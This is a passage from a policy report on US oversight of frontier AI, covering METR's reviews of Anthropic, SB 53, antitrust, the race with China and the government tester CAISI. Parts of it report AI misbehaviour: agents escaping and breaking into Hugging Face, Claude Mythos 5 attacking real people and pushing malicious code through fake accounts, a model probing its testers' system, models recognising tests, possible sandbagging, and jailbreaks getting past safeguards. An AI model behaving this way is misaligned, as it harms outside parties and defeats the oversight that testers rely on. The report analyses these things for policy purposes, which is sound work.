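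Who decided to hold back these models matters more than why. Nobody forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos, so companies don't always put sales first. OpenAI's September halt is weaker evidence of unprompted restraint, since it followed the Hugging Face hack and Florida's lawsuit. All of these companies held back a model because their own staff thought it might be dangerous. A law would matter most for a company that hadn't looked for the danger or had decided to accept it.

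OpenAI may have come close to being such a company. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, and that the company ignored these concerns.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has looked more closely at Anthropic than any other outsider whose findings are public. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

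Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

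A person can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. A homeowner with an unreliable smoke alarm might still correctly believe that the house won't burn down tonight because nobody has turned on the stove. But the reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk is low will get weaker each time Anthropic succeeds in training a more capable model.

Earlier in the year, METR had made a similar criticism in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluding that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR examined the same subject in the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

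Anthropic has since expanded outside access to its systems. From 15 October, it gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic can't veto METR's analysis of its risks. But it can still remove confidential details. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a good reason to hide training methods from rivals, but a government evaluator with a duty of confidentiality could read the same evidence and act on it.

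Outside scrutiny has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and disclosed three in July. It found a fourth only in August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its mistake, but it might not have found the fourth case if METR hadn't asked for the transcripts.

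Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses the ties, and its repeated criticism of Anthropic suggests that they haven't made it timid. But the point about authority is correct, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR tells it that its evidence is inadequate.

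METR also depends on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI cooperated on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside AI companies. xAI did not take part.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

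The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company may have to dismiss people who leak secrets, even if they meant well. But an outside evaluator like METR learns much of what it knows from staff, who will be more careful about what they say if they think a conversation could get them fired. Existing law may not protect them. SB 53 covers employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the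 company, but not those who report it to a private evaluator. A federal law could protect employees who talk to approved evaluators and let an independent official investigate disputes like this one.

### A year of SB 53

California's SB 53 tests whether compulsory disclosure is enough when the developer still makes the safety decisions. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues examine the law a year after it passed. They describe it as a way to gather evidence, with the state checking what companies disclose, before legislators settle on stricter rules.

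The law's clearest success so far is that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Singer and colleagues call it a critical first step, but think California still needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement. Since working on their report, one contributor has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

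The law gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can owe a penalty for breaking their published frameworks. Anthropic now has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and complains that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei again cites the need for flexibility. Making a framework enforceable is of limited use if the company can move its more ambitious promises to another document.

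Under SB 53, California's attorney general can go to court over whether a company followed its own safety framework, which nobody could do with the 2023 pledges. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. But OpenAI writes the framework itself, so it could remove the ambiguity by weakening the requirement.

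### The antitrust problem

If a company would lose too much by slowing down alone, the companies could agree to slow down together. The subscribers who sued four AI companies on 18 September say the companies have already done this, and treat the leaders' public support for slower development as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

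The subscribers may struggle to prove their case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that showing competitors behaved alike isn't enough, because they may have made the same decision independently. Companies can also legally lobby the government together, even for a law that restricts competition. Amodei and Altman can therefore both ask Congress to slow AI down without breaking antitrust law.

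A private agreement to delay models would be much riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that competition led to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies that agreed on a six-month pause would have to explain why their case was different, and they could owe three times their customers' losses if they failed.

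Trump's signature on the accord wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for fixing prices merely because federal officials knew about the scheme and tacitly approved. The accord is probably legal, because hiring auditors and sharing safety standards doesn't stop the companies from competing. But antitrust law still discourages them from agreeing on a more demanding precaution that would limit competition.

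Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements without creating a regulator. That would remove the legal risk, but any company could still refuse to join, or could quit when it fell behind. Customers would also have reason to worry about what else the companies discussed.

### What early 2027 could reveal

The accord's first deadlines are very easy to meet, because a large company can hire an auditor and convene a board committee in a few weeks. Missing them would therefore badly damage the case for self-policing, while meeting them would help it only slightly. None of the four commitments requires publication, so it would mean more if the companies named their auditors, let them publish their findings and set a date for the first report.

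From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report. The summary won't name the companies, but readers could compare the number of incidents in it with the number that journalists and evaluators have found. A large gap would suggest that even a legal duty to report isn't working well.

The best evidence would come from a case in which an auditor tells a company, shortly before a profitable release, that its model isn't ready. If the company delays the release and lets the auditor publish the finding, and other companies later do the same, Congress would have less need to create a power to order changes. If a company replaces the auditor instead, it won't have broken any federal AI law. Microsoft and Amazon haven't promised to hire an auditor under the accord.

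## Whether oversight would cost the United States its lead over China

Congress can require all American developers to take the precautions that some now take voluntarily, but it can't require the same of Chinese developers. Opponents of regulation therefore argue that any American delay gives China an advantage. They say that American models are only a few months ahead, and that testing would use up some of those months while Chinese developers carried on as before. Because the best models are useful in war, they argue, the United States would end up less safe.

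The argument that oversight would let China catch up holds only if the US lead is short, oversight causes real delay, China doesn't slow down too, and a lead in released models brings a military advantage. If the lead were three years, for example, a 30-day review would barely reduce it.

### How long the lead is

The most recent estimate of the lead is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first publicly available closed model to have reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight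 model came out in the next 29 days.

Other tests show longer gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January. In October, Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months in computer security, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate concerns GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which scored 160 on Epoch's security index, between OpenAI's best models of March (157) and April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

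The gap in computer security seems to be narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train for a test they have seen. A single test can even reverse the ranking. In a Chinese essay on AI governance, Zhou Li (2026) points out that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws, although Epoch's broader index puts GLM-5.3 months behind.

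These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so it trailed Kimi by about three months. Chinese companies also have closed models, and laboratories in both countries have models they haven't released. The figures leave out chips too. If two countries have equally good models but one has enough chips to run ten times as many copies, that country is more powerful.

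Raschka's method measures the American lead from the date a model is released to the public. A 30-day government review before release would therefore shorten the measured lead by 30 days, even if the American developer knew as much as before.

### How much delay testing would cause

The American government hasn't published figures on how long its tests have delayed models, and the 30 days of access in the June 2026 order are a maximum. Mantell and Stewart report that Google staged the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, giving it to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later, on 13 October. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for much longer, but that was initially the company's own decision.

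Suppose Congress requires a 30-day review before each release, an American developer finishes a new model every 90 days, and a Chinese developer matches each model 90 days after the American developer finishes it. The American developer works on its next model while officials test the last one, so each release is 30 days late but the delays don't add up. Its lead in released models falls from 90 days to 60 and stays there.

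A limit on internal use can slow development itself, because developers use each model to help build the next. If a developer had to wait 30 days before using a new model in its research, and its research stopped in the meantime, each generation would take 120 days instead of 90. The table shows the lead under each rule, assuming no other delay to release.

| American model | No rule | 30-day review before release | 30-day wait before internal use, research stops | Same wait, research continues at two-thirds speed |
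|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Second | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 80 days |
| Third | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 70 days |
| Fourth | 90 days | 60 days | None | 60 days |

The last column is more realistic than the one before it, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Even so, that rule would eliminate the whole lead by the tenth model. Delays from a limit on training computation could add up in the same way. Concern about China is therefore a much stronger argument against the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth than against a test before release.

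Delays from pre-release review could also grow if the government had too few testers to keep up with new models. A smaller problem is that a late release would postpone feedback from users, which some developers may learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain an advantage by training directly on this feedback.

The example probably overstates the damage in one respect, because it assumes that a Chinese developer learns nothing from the American model it is trying to match. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities. China calls American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according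 to a headline in The Straits Times. But if the committees are right, delaying an American release would delay some Chinese models too, because a developer can't copy a model until it has access to it. If the Chinese model in the example were delayed by 15 days, the lead would be 75 days instead of 60.

### China's own rules

China already checks some generative AI services before they launch. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this works much like a licence. Separate rules have required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025.

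China's rules for checking AI services before launch mainly concern content, including political content. They don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't slow research. Still, Moonshot and Zhipu work under these rules and are only months behind the United States. This is some evidence that a country can check AI services before launch without ruining its AI industry, though it is little guide to how a heavier safety test would affect one.

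Chinese officials have also been planning for a loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework of September 2024. It raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which direct developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. The latest version of the safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating" trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

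The strongest language came in November, in an essay published under the name Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that humans didn't intend and even threaten human survival. It also attacks countries that impose unilateral export controls and form exclusive clubs, so it serves China's diplomatic interests too. But the journal's main readers are Party officials, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as a show for foreigners.

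China's AI legislation has lagged behind its official statements. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up its AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can experiment under lighter rules. Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency had made a similar promise on 31 July. As of 4 November, China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

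China therefore regulates AI more than people who make the race argument usually assume, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may train a better model. American legislators should assume for now that China won't slow down unless it gets something in return.

### Whether an earlier release brings military advantage

The Pentagon wants new models quickly, but it doesn't have to wait for their public release, as the NSA's reported early use of Mythos showed.

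Computer security offers the best evidence that a few months' lead is worth having. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models, including Mythos, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with a similar ability to build complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

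This is evidence that a lead matters, but not that America should release its models faster. The five months were valuable because defenders had the model and most attackers didn't. An immediate public release would have lost much of that advantage. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to restrict a single American model. He was right that the restriction could only delay attackers, but defenders used the time well.

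Restrictions can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. If a regulator required models to refuse every request involving malicious code, more security teams would turn to Chinese models.

Outside computer security, how well a military uses its current model probably matters more than having a newer one. Central Command continued to rely on Claude after Trump's ban, which suggests that replacing one model with another is hard. If a military takes a year to fit a model into its command systems, it gains little from getting that model a month earlier.

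### Protecting the lead from theft

Some safety rules would lengthen the American lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of an unreleased model, they would wipe out a 90-day lead at once. A security rule that delayed American developers by ten days would still lengthen the lead on average if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 11 percentage points.

This reply holds for security rules but not for every kind of oversight. For example, testing whether a model helps people make pathogens does nothing to stop China from getting the model.

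### Chip export controls

Controls on chips may affect the gap more than release dates do. In October 2022 the United States began restricting the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Suppose leading developers quadruple their training computation each year, doubling it every six months. If export controls left a Chinese developer with half the chips it would otherwise have had, they would set it back about six months, six times as long as a 30-day review.

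A June essay by Yang Jianlei in the Chinese Communist Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* partly supports this reasoning. Yang named dependence on others for high-end training chips as one of China's main technical bottlenecks, but also argued that outside pressure could force Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. The controls may therefore slow China now but make its developers harder to slow later.

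Electricity constraints and the copying of American models could both make the controls less effective. Zhou describes electricity as replacing chips as the main constraint on AI's growth. Yang counts China's power supply among its greatest strengths, so a race limited by electricity would suit China better than one limited by chips. Copying would weaken the controls because a developer that learns from an American model's answers needs fewer chips to catch up. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 while it was on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

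US policy on chip exports has been less consistent than the argument about a race with China would suggest. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Officials who would let China have these chips for the sake of sales can hardly argue that a month of safety testing is too risky.

### Losing customers to Chinese models

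American companies are already adopting Chinese models even though there is no federal testing law. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese open-weight models for customer service, coding and inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The House committees that examined the three companies attribute the trend to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. They found that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance.

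The committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the spread of Chinese AI models with that of Huawei's equipment. Many small American telephone carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove than a radio mast, because people can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They expect China to charge more once foreign companies depend on its models. There is some evidence for this, since under new licences some large users already have to negotiate separate terms.

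The report shows that American developers can lose customers, but the reasons it gives have more to do with price than regulation. A 30-day test of the next Claude or GPT model would hardly affect a delivery company that wants a cheap model it can modify. Rules that stopped Amazon or Meta from publishing weights would affect it greatly, because they would remove the American alternative. According to a study by MIT and Hugging Face cited by 凤凰网, Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide open-model downloads over the past year, and American models for 15.8 per cent. If Congress wants to protect the American share, it should be more careful with liability for open-weight models than with tests of the largest closed ones.

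The chairmen also show why deregulation alone wouldn't solve the problem. They want Washington to build up American open-weight models and punish illicit copying. They also want it to find out which Chinese models companies are running, which is a form of oversight.

Researchers might also leave for countries with lighter rules. A short review before release seems unlikely to make many of them move, but a long ban on the experiments they most want to run would be more likely to do so.

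### What an agreement with China would change

If both countries accepted the same limits, the US lead would stop shrinking. In the earlier example, the developer that halted research for 30 days in each generation lost its whole lead by the fourth model. If its Chinese rival took the same pauses, both would need 120 days per generation and the lead would stay at 90 days. The strict limits that are hardest to defend when one country adopts them alone could therefore become acceptable under an agreement.

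So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026), but the leaders didn't sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that a week later the talks had not begun, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

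Chinese officials may prefer to start with less sensitive subjects. A follow-up article on *Qiushi*'s website recommends beginning with areas such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because full agreement is unlikely soon. It also says each country must be free to choose its own form of regulation. That would rule out a single set of rules, but not a narrow deal in which each side keeps its own law and accepts a few common limits.

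Any such deal needs verification, because a country that cheated could gain a lead. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that large data centres use, to help detect a forbidden training run. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had used an existing model to automate its research, because the same data centre could be running the model to answer customers' questions. A 30-day pause in internal use would therefore be one of the hardest limits to check.

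Verification would also require powers that the American government doesn't have. It could hardly assure China that OpenAI was keeping to a limit if its own officials had no right to inspect the company. A domestic inspection law might therefore have to come before a treaty, even though strict limits would be safe to adopt only once the treaty was in place.

### Evidence that would settle the question

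The government could answer much of the question about delay by publishing, for each model it tests, the date the developer was otherwise ready to release it and the date it was released. The race argument against testing is weak if the difference is usually two weeks, but if it is usually four months, testing alone would use up the whole US lead as Raschka measures it.

Chinese release dates would show how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. If an American model is delayed and its Chinese equivalents still come out on time, the United States has lost part of its lead. If the Chinese models are late too, the loss is much smaller. One late model would be weak evidence, because developers also miss release dates for reasons of their own.

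The two countries' total capability will be hard to compare because the most useful evidence would be the number of chips each can use and the quality of its unreleased models, and intelligence agencies know more about both than the public does. China's AI law will be easier to judge. If the published text covers models that companies use only internally, Chinese developers will face a limit that no American federal law imposes. If it covers only public services, as the 2023 rules do, American legislators will have little reason to expect Chinese developers to slow their research.

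## Whether the government can judge frontier models competently

Testing a model before release is worth the delay only if the testers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Every strong form of oversight proposed in the bills depends on that ability. CAISI has done careful work with very little money, but nobody in government or industry yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe.

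### CAISI's money and people

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, counts a loan from a federal technology fund and puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His draft Great American AI Act would provide that much, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*.

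IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead. The table shows how many people each budget would pay for at that rate if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside contracts.

| Budget | Per year | Technical staff, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Current funding from Congress | $10 million | 28 |
| Current funding plus the loan | $15 million | 42 |
| White House request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | 77 |
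| IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | $84 million | 240 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 285 |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and studied over 30 frontier systems in its first two years. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same in either country. Still, it is odd that Britain spends eight times as much as the United States on testing models that mostly come from American companies.

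The US government could rely on British test results, but it has made that harder. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Pay is a bigger obstacle for CAISI than computing. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, while AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. CAISI can rent chips when it needs them, and IFP's budget puts computing at only 8 per cent of staff costs.

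CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November CAISI still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

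### Published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows that the center can do good work. CAISI ran the model on rented chips and gave it nine sets of problems in computer security, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it was closer in ability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

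The design of CAISI's evaluation makes its answer more believable than DeepSeek's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used problems that weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't easily have trained on them. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, to check that a poor result on other tests wouldn't be due to a mistake in running the model.

CAISI combined the results using a method from school exams that estimates each model's ability and each problem's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a problem that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

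CAISI can also work fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the British institute published their joint findings, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. In one test, Kimi tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

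The published evaluations are less reassuring about CAISI's independence. Its first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, found that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The finding is useful, but in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". A regulator would also have to publish results that embarrass American companies.

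CAISI did this under its old name in November 2024, when it reported with the British institute that testers could routinely get round the safeguards built into Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Publishing such findings may be harder now. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Kimi assessment came out a month later, so any ban wasn't total, but according to ABC News, CAISI had stopped publishing research by November.

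### Tests of American models before release

Most of CAISI's work on American models is private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be capable of writing one, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak will be able to use that capability.

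The best public example of CAISI changing an American product is ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release, so the fix didn't delay the launch.

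It is harder to say whether a government test has ever changed a release. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Officials may have based the request on test results, or on what OpenAI had told them about the model. The metrics in the voluntary testing framework are secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), so outsiders can't check the officials' judgement.

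### Why a test can't prove that a model is safe

Testers know a model can write a working attack once it has done so, but they learn much less from a failure. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, a team that ran only five attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.9^5), and might have reported that the model couldn't do it. To be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions and tools they had used.

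Those instructions and tools make a large difference. A model does better with more time, good software for running commands, and a prompt that suits it. CAISI's scores on one popular coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks this is probably because of its prompt, its tools and its limit on how much text the model may process. Low scores are harmless when CAISI is comparing models under the same conditions, but they are a more serious problem when a regulator wants to know the worst a model could do, because criminals will keep trying new methods for months after the test ends.

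Safeguards are difficult to test for the same reason. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a way around the protections of every system it tested. The time needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is progress, but a tester who stopped after an hour would have approved safeguards that could be broken with several hours of work.

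Models also cheat, which can make them look more capable than they are. UK AISI reports that it accidentally made one security test impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, and set off a security alert. The institute treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August the British institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used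 fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute paused its riskiest security tests and resumed most of its work about two months later with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new American agency could make the same mistake, given that one of the best-funded government testers in the world did.

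These limits favour a power to stop models over a licensing system. Testers can often show the danger that an official needs to justify stopping a model, but clean results can't establish that a model is safe enough to license. Licensing could still be worthwhile if the certificate means only that the developer passed demanding tests, but the public may think it means more.

### Models that recognise a test

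Some models behave as if they suspect they are being tested. In one of the British institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. The finding is part of a wider study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

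The 96 per cent figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 misled its testers, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. The figure also comes from a single evaluation, and a more realistic one might produce a lower number.

It does make good behaviour in that evaluation weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In 100 runs, the model would have raised the possibility of a test in about 96. Suppose it misbehaves in the other four at the same rate as Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise, about 21 per cent. The testers would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those four runs, so they could collect 100 clean runs from a model that misbehaves a fifth of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

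Anthropic has some evidence that its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those of Opus 5.5, a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity linked a specific choice to the model's awareness of a test. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and the British institute also disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The explanation could be better training or more awareness of tests, and a regulator would need to know which.

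Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. A model that writes a working attack has shown that it can, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. But a model might deliberately do badly. The British institute found that models can do this when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). That finding is reassuring but a year old, and Anthropic's August risk assessment lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

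### Why computing power is a poor guide

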